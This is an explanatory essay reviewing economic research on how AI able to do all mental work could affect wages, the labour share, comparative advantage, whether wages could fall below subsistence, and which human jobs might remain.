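The theorem is more convincing than the estimates. Autor and Kausik's formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, measured in dollars for the United States. If capital is measured in thousands of dollars, the same formula and coefficient give an American wage loss instead of a gain. The underlying problem is that the data don't show how much capital does the work of one person.

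In Korinek and Suh's model, with their parameters and a fixed amount of capital, wages peak when 58 percent of tasks are automated. Their economy starts at 61 percent, already past that peak, so wages rise under business as usual only because capital keeps growing. In both papers, wages can rise while the labour share falls, but the papers differ on whether more automation would raise wages today without more investment.

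Autor and Kausik add that their result requires competition. If the labour share falls because firms gain power over prices, workers lose income without the compensating rise in productivity. The result also applies only to moderate changes from today's economy. With a fixed amount of capital, their equation gives a wage of zero if the labour share falls to zero.

### Slow adoption

In Korinek and Suh's main model, firms can use machines for a task as soon as the technology allows. Narayanan thinks adoption will be much slower. He and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

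Narayanan's main example is the electrification of factories. Steam-powered factories had one big engine that drove all the machinery through belts and gears. Owners gained little when they only replaced the engine with electric power. It took them 40 years to learn to send power wherever it was needed, rearrange the building around an assembly line, and change how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan expects reorganising work around AI to take decades too, and thinks it has hardly begun.

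In software, he argues, writing code was perhaps a third of the job. Engineers also decide what to build and take responsibility for delivering something that works, and AI has not reduced that work. Reliability is another obstacle. Over about two years of new models, the accuracy of AI agents rose sharply, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time is useful if it always succeeds at the same tasks, but much less useful if it might fail at any task.

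Narayanan also cites jobs that were predicted to disappear but haven't. Hinton predicted a decade ago that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years, but there are now more of them. The number of human translators has stayed about the same, even though AI almost matched their quality nearly a decade ago.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

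This is good evidence that adoption will be slower than progress in the laboratory. That matters for wages because slower automation gives capital more time to accumulate.

But tractors eventually replaced most horses, even though farmers adopted them slowly. In 1915 a tractor maker assured farmers in a booklet that "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs. Early tractors were poor substitutes, and even in 1940 most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. By 1960 the horse population was 85 percent below its peak.

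Narayanan's examples also involve AI that does only part of a job. Having people decide what software to build slows the work, but obsoleting AI could make those decisions too. Firms might also need to reorganise less to use it than they did to use electricity. Unlike an electric motor, AI that can do a whole job could replace each employee who leaves, and new firms could start with hardly any staff. Narayanan says that his framework applies until some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, and that staying ahead of AI may become impossible in the distant future. His expectation that people will remain in charge rests partly on his political view that society should refuse to let AI own and run companies.

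Some delays would remain even with obsoleting AI. Narayanan points out that clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. But slow trials do not protect the pay of the scientists who design the drugs. If AI can do their work for less, those scientists lose bargaining power.

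## What would a person's mental work be worth once AI can do all of it?

A person's mental work would be worth roughly what it costs to run the computers that could do it instead. That could be a great deal or a few cents, depending on how much computing the work takes and what else those computers could do. No such AI exists yet, so these answers come from economic models, which mostly agree on what would set the wage but disagree about whether people could live on it.

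### The compute-equivalent wage

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out wages for an economy in which AI can do every kind of work. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The AI in this model does physical work too, by controlling machines, so it goes further than obsoleting AI. The reasoning has five steps:

1. Either a person or a computer can do any task. Each task has a compute cost, which is the amount of computing it takes to match an hour of a person's work.
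2. Compute, or computing capacity, is limited. Its owners rent it out wherever it earns the most, so a unit of compute ends up earning the same on every task that computers do.
3. When a person does an hour of this work, some compute becomes free to produce something else.
4. The person's hour is therefore worth the price of compute multiplied by the amount of compute it frees. An employer who had to pay more would rent compute instead, and one who offered less would lose the worker to a competitor.
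5. Most people can do several kinds of work, and they earn the most from whichever kind takes the most compute to replace.

The result is the compute-equivalent wage:

hourly wage = price of compute × compute needed to replace an hour of work

Suppose a processor rents for $2 an hour. If AI needs 1,000 processors for an hour to match an hour of a person's work, that person can earn up to $2,000 an hour. If AI needs only one processor, the most an employer will pay is $2 an hour, even though AI can do the job equally well in both cases. Long training doesn't raise this limit, because some skills that people need years to learn take very little computing.

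Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, puts rough prices on the same idea. In 2024, cloud companies rented out the H100, a leading AI chip, for $2 to $5 an hour. Zhu assumes that a top model needs one H100 for an hour to do an hour of skilled mental work, and that a small model doing simpler work needs a twentieth of that. The ceilings on hourly pay are then:

| | Small model, chip at $2 | Top model, chip at $2 | Top model, chip at $5 |
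|---|---|---|---|
| AI gets twice as much done per hour as the person | $0.05 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| AI and the person get the same amount done | $0.10 | $2.00 | $5.00 |
| The person gets twice as much done as AI | $0.20 | $4.00 | $10.00 |

Office pay is far above this ceiling. But the ceiling applies only to hours of work that AI can take over completely, and in most jobs current AI can't take over the whole day. Zhu thinks the ceiling already holds for sorting and summarising documents in bulk. The ceiling assumes one chip per worker, and it rises or falls in proportion to that number.

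Zhu also calculates that the ceiling will sink toward zero if AI programs keep getting more efficient while the rent on a chip stays the same. But the rent would probably rise. If AI became twice as efficient at everything, a chip would produce twice as much in an hour, and firms would give up twice as much output to rent it. In Restrepo's model these two changes cancel out, and wages don't change. People lose when AI gets better at their own work faster than at everything else.

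### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods, doing science and making decisions. If the amount of such work stayed fixed while everything else grew, its price would rise without limit. Other work is supplementary. People value it, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Restrepo's suggested examples are the arts, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics.

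AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work. If people were the only ones who could run power stations, for example, a growing economy would bid up their pay until it became worth using compute to do the job. People may still work in power stations alongside AI after that, for the compute-equivalent wage.

People may continue to do all of the supplementary work, but only while it pays less than the compute needed to replace them. Suppose that replacing a judge for an hour takes 50 processors at $2 each. If enough people want to be judges that the pay settles at $60 an hour, nobody will spend $100 on compute to replace them. If the pay rose above $100, someone would.

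Wages don't fall to zero in this model because compute always has another valuable use, but that depends on AI being able to do physical work. If AI could do all mental work but people still had to do the building, nursing and cooking, physical work would limit the economy's output. If better plans couldn't make up for a shortage of physical workers, extra compute would add less and less, like further improvements to the restaurant's recipes in Kording and Marinescu's model. The price of compute would then fall toward zero, and so would the value of human mental work. People would have to live on what they earned from physical work, which might be quite a lot.

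### Why labour's share falls toward zero

The number of people and the compute needed to replace each of them stay roughly fixed in the long run. Total pay therefore levels off, while compute keeps growing and its owners' income grows with it. Restrepo shows that labour's share of income cannot exceed people's share of the total capacity to do work, measured in compute.

If people and computers have equal capacity, labour gets at most half of national income. If computers have nine times as much, labour gets at most 10 percent, and if they have 99 times as much, at most 1 percent. The wage can be the same in all three cases. When labour's share is 1 percent, output would fall by only half a percent if half of all workers stayed home, which is why Restrepo's paper is titled "We Won't Be Missed".

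AI doing all mental work would be a far bigger change than any so far. The American labour share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, according to Autor and Kausik.

The share would not collapse as soon as somebody invented the right software, because computing capacity would still be limited. Restrepo cites an estimate from early 2023 that the world's computers can do about 10²¹ calculations a second, and another that a human brain does between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Even at the low figure for the brain, those computers could replace only about 100,000 people. Matching 8 billion people would take 80,000 times as much capacity. But AI may need much less computing than a brain to do the same job, in which case the share could fall sooner.

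Restrepo's equations imply that if AI also took over scientific research, wages would keep rising as technology improved. But output would rise faster, so labour's share of output would fall toward zero.

### Gradual and jagged transitions

How people's wages reach the compute-equivalent level depends on whether firms are waiting for computers or for software. Suppose a patent translator earns $150 an hour because few people can do the work, and matching an hour of it takes ten processors.

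In a gradual transition, the software already exists, but every industry wants processors, so they rent for $40 an hour. At that rent, replacing the translator would cost $400, so nobody does it. As firms build more processors, the rent falls, and at $15 an hour replacing the translator costs $150. From then on, the translator's pay falls gradually with the price of compute.

In a jagged transition, processors are plentiful and already rent for $2, but no program can do the translation. Once someone writes one, replacing the translator costs $20, and pay drops from $150 to $20 as soon as employers switch. The lost $130 was extra pay for doing something no machine could do.

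Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout a gradual transition, although some workers lose ground as AI takes over their tasks. In a jagged transition, total wages can suddenly rise or fall. Workers whose tasks AI can't yet do may earn very high pay for a time, while others lose most of theirs at once. These results assume that all work is a bottleneck and that more compute in one part of the economy makes people more valuable in others.

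Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, expect computers to be the obstacle to automation in some kinds of work and software in others. They cite an estimate from computer vision research that people will remain cheaper than AI for decades in tasks it can already do, even if the cost of AI halves every year. They also doubt that compute will keep growing as it has. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year in 1994–2004 but by 8 percent a year in 2008–2013, though progress in AI chips has held up better.

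They also cited ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which the best AI scored 16 percent and the average person 62 percent, as a sign that some abilities might need far more compute. AI scores have since risen well above 16 percent, so the example is now weaker evidence. When the gap between AI and people narrows this quickly, workers have little time to adjust.

### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

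The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks most people could have well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better than people at everything. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he imagines an amount of compute that could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 in that hour but has nothing more valuable to do, so it makes sense to use the AI for engineering and have the human see the patient.

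Many readers missed that Smith's argument requires a limit on AI that does not also apply to people. Compute is the obvious candidate, since human brains don't use any.

Suppose that in an hour a processor can write ten reports or teach five lessons, while a person can write one report or teach one lesson. Each lesson means two fewer reports if the processor teaches it but only one fewer if the person does, so the person has the comparative advantage in teaching, despite being worse at both jobs.

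A person who teaches a lesson saves a fifth of a processor-hour, which is enough for two reports. As long as processors do some of the teaching as well, a lesson therefore sells for as much as two reports. The table shows what happens as firms add compute and the price of a report falls:

| Price of a report | Price of a lesson | A processor earns per hour | A person earns per hour writing | A person earns per hour teaching |
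|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | $40.00 | $200.00 | $20.00 | $40.00 |
| $1.00 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| $0.10 | $0.20 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.20 |

Comparative advantage holds in every row, so the person always does better by teaching and buying reports than by writing them. But in the last row an hour of teaching earns only 20 cents. That equals the compute-equivalent wage, which is the price of a fifth of a processor-hour when a full one costs $1. Anyone who could earn more from physical work would give up teaching.

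Restrepo explains why AI doesn't leave all the lessons to people. In the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo's example of two countries trading two goods, only one country has to specialise completely. When one country is much larger, it makes both goods and its costs set the price of each, and AI would be in that country's position.

Smith correctly replies to critics that no amount of compute can make comparative advantage irrelevant. Smith also argues that the value of AI's other uses keeps rising without limit and could raise wages too, but that argument is weaker. The total value of those uses may rise every year, but pay depends on the least valuable use that still gets compute. In Restrepo's model, the value of that use falls as compute grows and then levels off, unless better technology raises it. A very rich customer might willingly pay $2,000 to see a doctor, but would have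 little reason to if AI offered the same appointment for $5, unless the customer wanted a human.

When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, Smith added an introduction stressing that good jobs were possible but not guaranteed. Smith's main worry is that AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people couldn't afford fuel or food. Something similar has happened with other resources. Farm businesses use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves households short. Growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. Smith suspects that chip factories will limit AI before energy does, because the cost of building one doubles about every four years, but still favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

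The teacher on 20 cents an hour may not be poor. An hour's pay still buys one lesson or two reports, as it did when a report cost $20. Before there were processors, an hour of work produced only one lesson or one report, so the teacher has gained. But the teacher also has to buy food. If compute makes food cheaper as well, 20 cents might buy a good meal, but it might not be enough if food needs land, which is in fixed supply.

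### Why total wages might not fall

Restrepo proves that under certain assumptions, total wages can't end up lower than they were before AGI. Suppose a country's wages totaled $10 trillion a year before AGI and $8 trillion after. Suppose also that 1 percent of the workforce, with every skill in its usual proportion, moved to a zone without AGI and worked there exactly as people did before AGI.

If doubling every input doubles output, a small copy of the old economy produces as much per person as the original did, so these workers produce $100 billion a year. The rest of the country loses what they used to add to output, which in a competitive market equals their pay of $80 billion. The move therefore raises the country's output by $20 billion. But a competitive economy would already have made any change that raised its output, so wages of $8 trillion are impossible. Employers would have bid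 pay back up to at least $10 trillion.

The proof concerns only the total, so it holds even if some people lose nearly everything, provided others gain enough. It also compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute at all. Today's workers already benefit from much automation, so Thompson and colleagues consider the gain to workers from moving from today's economy to AGI "much less assured".

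In Korinek and Suh's example with 100 tasks, full automation returns the wage to its level before any automation. That satisfies Restrepo's rule, but a worker who had earned the peak wage would lose almost 80 percent of it.

The workers in the zone also need tools. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) proves a similar result for an economy with ordinary machinery. New technology raises average wages if doubling all inputs doubles output, markets stay competitive, interest rates stay constant, and machines don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Owners of capital then earn no more on each dollar than before, so the rest of the gain goes to workers.

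Caselli and Manning's guarantee depends on constant interest rates, which is a strong assumption for an economy that has just invented AGI. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, the return on capital more than triples, so the guarantee doesn't apply and wages can collapse. Philip Trammell, an economist who studies advanced AI, describes a related danger in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025). He considers capital that can either produce things by itself or equip human workers. If the first use improves much faster than the second, investors move their money there, workers are left with fewer tools, and wages can fall toward zero.

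Even in simple models, it is unclear how low wages would end up. Trammell calls Korinek and Suh's calculation of a low wage misguided because equally reasonable ways of changing their formula to represent full automation give very different wages.

### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Matthew Barnett argues that they could in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), published by a research group that tracks progress in AI. Barnett's AGI, like Restrepo's, can do physical as well as mental work. The argument uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

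Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land, which stands for anything essential that investment can't produce more of. The exponents measure how much each input matters. Every AGI adds to L because it can do anything a worker can. The wage is labour's marginal product, which in this formula is a × Y ÷ L.

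Barnett gives no values for the exponents. With 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, chosen only for illustration, the formula gives these results:

| What changes | Wage compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 10 times as much labour | 40% |
| 1,000 times as much labour | 6% |
| 1,000 times as much labour and capital | 50% |
| 1,000 times as much labour and capital, and technology twice as good | 100% |

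Wages could crash quickly if AGIs multiplied faster than the factories, roads and other equipment they needed. Barnett finds this plausible because the world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge job. But AGIs could also help build railways and invent better technology, and Barnett thinks wages may well hold up or rise for many years after AGI arrives.

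The long-run argument is that invention must eventually slow down. If productivity grew just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, more AGIs and capital have to share the same land and energy, and each additional worker adds less.

For most of history, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved, labour became scarce, and pay recovered. Barnett points out that AGI would remove this floor. An AGI doesn't need food, and it could cost less to run than a person costs to feed, so the supply of labour would not shrink when people could no longer live on the wage. AGIs might even make food more expensive by taking up land that could have been farmed.

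Barnett guesses that wages have about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a two-in-three chance by 2125. These odds allow for laws that protect human workers and customers who prefer human workers. Barnett is fairly optimistic about how people would live even then, because they could have income from investments, governments or charity.

The formula supports the long-run worry better than it supports the odds for 2045. With land's exponent at 0.1, labour and capital would have to grow about ten-trillion-fold for scarce land to cut wages to a twentieth. A wage crash within 20 years would almost have to come from the number of AGIs growing faster than the supply of equipment, or from land becoming a much tighter constraint. The formula can't represent a tighter land constraint because it fixes landowners' share of income.

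### Where the two arguments part

Restrepo and Barnett agree that AI could do any job and that competition would set pay at what a worker adds to output. Restrepo assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs, so doubling both doubles output, however large the economy already is. Barnett assumes that land and energy are also scarce and that their supply is fixed, so doubling labour and compute less than doubles output.

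This matters for the zone without AGI because its workers have to outbid the AI economy for fields, fuel and minerals. If AI has driven up the rent on a field, the zone can no longer farm at the old cost, and the proof fails. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Thompson and colleagues reply that Restrepo's results would hold only if AI replaced materials, space and energy as well as workers.

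Restrepo's argument shows that wages and rents combined can't fall, even if land stays scarce. "We own these other factors just as we own labor", Restrepo writes. But nearly everyone is born able to work, while many people never own land, so this result does little to reassure tenants. Caselli and Manning qualify their own theorem in the same way. If robots needed some rare mineral, the gains from new technology might go to whoever owned the mine.

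Trammell's analysis confirms that this is the crucial premise. In a simple model, AI reliably lowers wages only if machines are very close substitutes for people and output grows more slowly than labour and capital combined. Barnett commented that these were almost exactly the conditions in the Epoch AI article.

Trammell thinks people often forget the second condition when they ask who would hire them if a robot could do the same job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour were enough for a day's legal work, the owner of the power station would charge much more for it than today's price, and the lawyer's pay would not have to fall.

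For now, the evidence favours Restrepo's assumption. Trammell notes that natural resources receive a fairly small share of the world's income, so leaving them out does little harm as long as the economy stays somewhat like today's. Barnett's assumption looks safer for an economy with a thousand times as many workers, which would not be much like today's. A rising share of income for the owners of land, energy and minerals would be an early sign of a shift toward such an economy.

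Smith's limits on data centres would rest on the same premise. Reserving some land and energy for uses other than AI would give people much of what the workers in Restrepo's zone need, but it would mean giving up whatever the extra data centres would have produced.

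## What work might people still be paid to do?

If AI could do all mental work, employers might still pay people for work that customers want a person to do, for work that law or custom reserves for people, for taking responsibility, and for physical work that robots can't yet do cheaply. Tens of millions of Americans already have jobs like these. The future pay for these jobs is less certain, because many displaced office workers would compete for them and some customers would have lost their own wages.

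### Susskind's three limits

The economist Daniel Susskind sorts the possibilities in *What Will Remain for People to Do?*. Susskind assumes machines that do every economically useful task more productively than people, and finds three limits that might still leave some tasks to people:

| Limit | Why a person gets the task | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| General equilibrium | People have a comparative advantage in it | The pay may be too low to live on |
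| Preference | Customers like a person to do it | Tastes may change, or machines may become so much better that customers switch |
| Moral | People believe a person ought to do it | The belief may rest partly on results, and machines' results keep improving |

Physical work matters for obsoleting AI because such AI might arrive years before capable robots. Susskind's machines can do physical work too, so it is not a separate limit for them.

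### Care, performance, teaching and craft

Chess is good evidence that people will pay to watch a person do what a machine does better. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero played a hundred games against the best rival program without losing. Yet Susskind notes that chess was more popular in 2022 than at any time since the world championship of 1972. Spectators enjoy seeing somebody push at the limits of human ability, which they don't get from watching a stronger machine.

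But millions of spectators can watch the same few players, so a performance can be popular without employing many people. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell points out that arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American GDP, and that wages in the sector make up less than 0.6 percent.

Care needs far more workers because a nurse can only look after a few patients at once. Susskind distinguishes understanding what someone feels from feeling it with them. Machines are already good at the first, but Susskind sees no progress on the second, which may be what a dying patient wants from a visitor. The objection is that customers often care more about the result than about human contact. Many people who once dealt with a friendly cashier or accountant now use a self-checkout or tax software.

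Preferences about care can also change with experience. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) analysed 944 people who talked about their feelings in real time with either a person or a chatbot. AI support was better only for people who had chosen it, but the conversation shifted preferences even among those who had not.

Teachers could keep their jobs but be paid less. Parents may want an adult in the room who knows their child, and leave the explaining and marking to AI. If AI took over the part of teaching that requires a degree, teachers' pay could fall, as inventory clerks' pay did in Autor and Thompson's figures.

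*What will be scarce?*, by the economist Alex Imas, uses Starbucks as an example for craft and hospitality. The company automated more of its coffee-making and ran its shops with fewer staff, then decided this had been a mistake and hired more baristas. Its chief executive said handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded customers to stay. That is a manager's explanation, and seats and ceramic cups don't need a barista, but the example does show a large company paying for human service it could have cut.

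### What people pay for human-made things

In the survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a person. In 16 experiments with 27,491 people, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans found that readers consistently thought less of creative writing when they believed AI had produced it. The study's abstract appears in a column by Lewis (2026), in *Selling Advice*. The average drop was 6.2 percent, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school.

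People who rate a work lower won't always pay less for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half learned that AI had written it, and the other half believed it was Brown's. The researchers then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. The offers were real, so readers who exaggerated their interest would have lost money or time.

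Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, a modest but clear difference. But the two groups offered almost the same amount of money, with average bids 0.2 cents apart, and almost the same amount of work. Even among the 37 percent who said they would pay more for human writing, the label made no significant difference to the bids. However, everybody had already read half the story and may have wanted to know how it ended, so the label might matter more to someone choosing a book in a shop.

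In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a market with 1,025 participants for computer games. Amateurs and creative professionals designed games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, testing the result and asking for changes, three times in all. An AI designer sent the same agent a single instruction and did not test the game. Buyers could then spend up to a dollar to play the new game for at least a minute instead of the plain one it was based on.

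In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. In a later study, the professionals' games also sold for less than the AI's. Both the amateurs and the professionals had expected to beat the AI.

Some buyers saw labels saying whether a person or an AI had designed each game, and others did not. Across the studies, the AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than people's when the games were unlabeled and 6.0 cents more when they were labeled, and the difference between those two gaps was not significant. Buyers who saw no labels could not tell the games apart, putting the chance of a human designer at 59 percent for the AI's games and 58 percent for people's.

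This is the strongest evidence against a general premium for human work, because buyers spent real money and the labels were clear. But an AI coding agent built the "human" games too, so buyers were choosing between AI alone and AI directed by a person. They also never met the designers, so the result is weak evidence about nursing or live music.

Imas has found a premium for objects that people can own. In an experiment with Graelin Mandel, people bid for physical art prints. Being the only copy raised a human-made print's value by 44 percent, but an AI-made print's by only 21 percent. Imas suspects that buyers think anyone could reproduce AI art, whatever the seller promises. In earlier experiments with Kristof Madarász, people offered roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, picked at random, could not have it.

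A possible explanation for these results is that people pay for a human maker mainly when the object is rare and they get to keep it. A minute of play or the end of a story is not especially rare and leaves the buyer with little to keep. None of the experiments tested this explanation directly, and they differ in many other ways.

### When buyers can't tell

A premium for human work helps human workers only if buyers can tell which work is human. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures came from a person or from AI, and named a favourite. People tended to think their favourite was human-made, whether or not it was. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47 percent chose an AI picture as their favourite. In every group, from the most hostile to the most enthusiastic, between a third and two fifths of people chose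 an AI picture as their favourite and thought a person had made it.

Suppose collectors would pay $100 for a picture they knew was human-made and $40 for one they knew was AI-made. If half the pictures sold as human-made are really AI-made, and nobody can tell which, a careful buyer will pay only about $70. Honest painters then lose $30 a picture because other sellers lie. Some of them will give up, which raises the share of fakes and lowers the price again.

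Certificates that a person did the work could help if buyers trusted them. Work done in person is easier to verify because buyers can see who is doing it, as they can at a concert, at least until robots can pass for people. Online therapists and novelists can't offer that proof.

### Work that law or custom reserves for people

People would keep some jobs however good AI became, because the rules allow only humans to do them. A Catholic who wants absolution needs a priest, even if a chatbot gives better advice. Citizens may also want to be governed and sentenced by humans rather than machines. Susskind cites the view that there is solidarity in one human judging another, since both can reason about what was done.

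An argument like this will last only if it doesn't depend on results. People who want human judges because they explain their decisions better might change their minds once AI gives better explanations. Better explanations wouldn't be a reason to switch for people who think only a person has the right to send another to prison, although Susskind expects even these purists to find their position harder to maintain as machines improve.

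Legislatures can also change the rules. Oregon banned drivers from pumping their own petrol in 1951, which kept attendants in work for decades, and largely dropped the ban in 2023. Judges and politicians are better placed than petrol attendants to protect their jobs, since they interpret and write the laws. But there are few of them; the US Congress has 535 voting members. Most people who work for a court or a legislature are clerks, researchers and assistants, and a law could require a human judge but still let AI draft the judgment.

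### Taking responsibility

If a bridge collapses, the engineer who approved the design can lose a licence, pay damages or go to prison. Software can't suffer any of these penalties, so clients and courts may want a person to answer for what AI does.

Patients seem to want this now. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review of earlier research, found nine studies that asked patients whether they preferred a doctor, AI or both. Most preferred a doctor who uses AI. In one study, 166 of 199 patients chose AI-assisted screening over either alternative. But some patients were willing to trust AI alone, particularly if it made more accurate diagnoses, so part of this demand may disappear as AI gets better.

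Even if the demand lasts, meeting it may not take many people. Suppose a doctor used to spend 20 minutes on each scan and now spends one minute approving the AI's report. The hospital needs only a twentieth as many doctors for this work, unless it orders 20 times as many scans. A law could require a longer check, but a doctor who knows less than the AI may have little to add in the other 19 minutes.

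Companies can take responsibility too. A firm that sells AI diagnoses could buy insurance and compensate patients harmed by its mistakes without employing a doctor, though this would not satisfy people who want a person to punish.

### Physical work while robots lag

Plumbers and builders could still be paid for their work because obsoleting AI might not have the robots to do it. How long this lasted would depend on the price of robots and how many hours a year each one worked.

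A robot that costs $60,000 and lasts five years would cost $3 an hour in a warehouse that runs it for 4,000 hours a year, ignoring power and repairs. A workshop that restores violins might have only 200 hours of work a year for it, which would raise the cost to $60 an hour. Robots should therefore reach busy, repetitive workplaces first. A general-purpose robot would weaken the violin restorer's position, because its cost could be spread over other work, such as bricklaying.

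Low pay would slow the adoption of robots, as it slowed the adoption of the power loom in Ulster. Employers would have little reason to buy a robot if displaced office workers would do the job cheaply. Competition from these workers would therefore keep people in physical work, but at low pay.

AI could also make skilled manual labor less scarce before robots could do it. An untrained person wearing a camera and an earpiece could repair a boiler if the AI explained which valve to turn. Experienced plumbers would still be faster and more dexterous, but their knowledge would be worth less. And since designing robots is mental work, obsoleting AI could speed up their development.

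### Would richer customers buy more human work?

Imas expects demand for human contact to grow as AI makes other things cheaper. People spend much of what they save on goods and services with a high income elasticity, meaning that spending on them grows faster than income. Imas thinks these will increasingly come from a "relational sector", where the person providing them is part of what the customer is buying. Mass production made shirts cheap by separating them from the weaver, and richer customers would now pay for the weaver's involvement.

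American spending already looks somewhat like this. In 2022, the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas also cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three quarters of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing and services to rising incomes, and the rest to changes in relative prices.

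Rich people may buy teaching and restaurant meals because they want good teaching and good meals, which until now only people could provide. Obsoleting AI with capable robots would remove that reason to pay people. Spending data from before such machines exist therefore can't show whether buyers want a person to do the work or just want it done well.

Trammell makes a different objection, which is that invention keeps giving people other things to buy. The Forethought essay works through it with a formula for how much enjoyment, *u*, someone gets:

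u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

*K* is the quantity of machine-made goods, and *L* is the quantity of human work that people value for its own sake. Each extra unit of either adds less enjoyment than the one before. *N* is the most enjoyment that machine-made goods could provide. The supply of machines can grow without limit while the number of people stays roughly fixed, so *L* is 1 throughout the table. The last two columns show the share of spending that goes to human work, first with *N* fixed at 10 and then with inventions that raise *N* as fast as *K*.

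| Machine-made goods per person | No new products | New products keep pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 30 | 20% | 3% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

Without new products, people eventually have so many machine-made goods that they would rather hear a song than own another car, and nearly all spending goes to singers. When new products keep appearing, people keep finding machine-made goods they want just as much. Singers in the last column don't get poorer, because a song buys the same quantity of machine-made goods in every row, but everyone who owns machines gets richer.

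Trammell thinks history looks more like the last column. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend their growing incomes on songs. A thousand years later, the share of income spent on songs is still close to zero, because people invented cars and smartphones. Trammell adds that enjoying human work takes time. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi won't take one with a driver even if the ride is free, and better machine-made entertainment would leave fewer evenings for the theatre.

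Imas replied with the weaker and more plausible claim that labour's share of income could fall while the relational sector remained a substantial part of the economy. Trammell's history is a strong argument against expecting most income to go to human performers, but it is less relevant to nurses and teachers, who have remained in demand through a century of new products. Trammell attributes this to machines' inability to do their work, an explanation nobody can test until machines are able to do it.

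### How many jobs, and at what pay?

The industries Imas has in mind, including education, care and hospitality, employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, or roughly three in ten workers. That figure is too high as an estimate of protected jobs, because it includes workers customers never meet, such as hospital billing clerks and restaurant dishwashers. It could also be too low, because AI might save customers money that they could then spend in these industries.

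The compute-equivalent ceiling doesn't limit pay for work that customers will accept only from a person, but competition from other people looking for that work still does. Suppose 100 people in a town work in care, teaching and entertainment for $30 an hour, so customers spend $3,000 an hour on them. AI then displaces 200 office workers, who all look for the same kind of work. If customers spend no more than before, the 300 workers get $10 an hour each. Spending would have to triple to keep pay at $30.

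Some newcomers would also find it hard to get relational jobs. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* suggests that these jobs will go to people with the right relationships rather than the right knowledge. A displaced accountant may be a good companion for an elderly widow, but she might prefer to pay a neighbour.

The office workers were also customers, and they have lost their wages. If townspeople can sell only human contact, the money for it has to come first from people with other income, such as the machines' owners. Suppose the owners spend $1,000 an hour on human work, and the workers spend half their pay on one another and half on machine-made goods. Total pay is then $1,000 + $500 + $250 and so on, or $2,000 an hour, which is $6.67 for each of the 300 workers. The owners would have to spend $4,500 an hour to bring each worker's hourly pay back to $30.

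Imas takes seriously the danger that demand could collapse if owners already had everything they wanted and everyone else had no money, but argues that the rich would keep buying because people never get enough of status and exclusivity. Trammell points out that the rich can also compete for status by owning racehorses, newspapers and space companies, or by being richer than each other. None of these requires many workers once machines can do the work.

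Cheap machine-made goods would make $6.67 go further than it does today. A government could also tax the machines' owners and give the money to everybody else, who would spend some of it on human work. Poor countries might have no machine owners to tax. Imas worries most about economies built on making goods for rich countries, because AI could replace their exports without first making their domestic customers rich.

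## Could the replacement of human thinking speed itself up?

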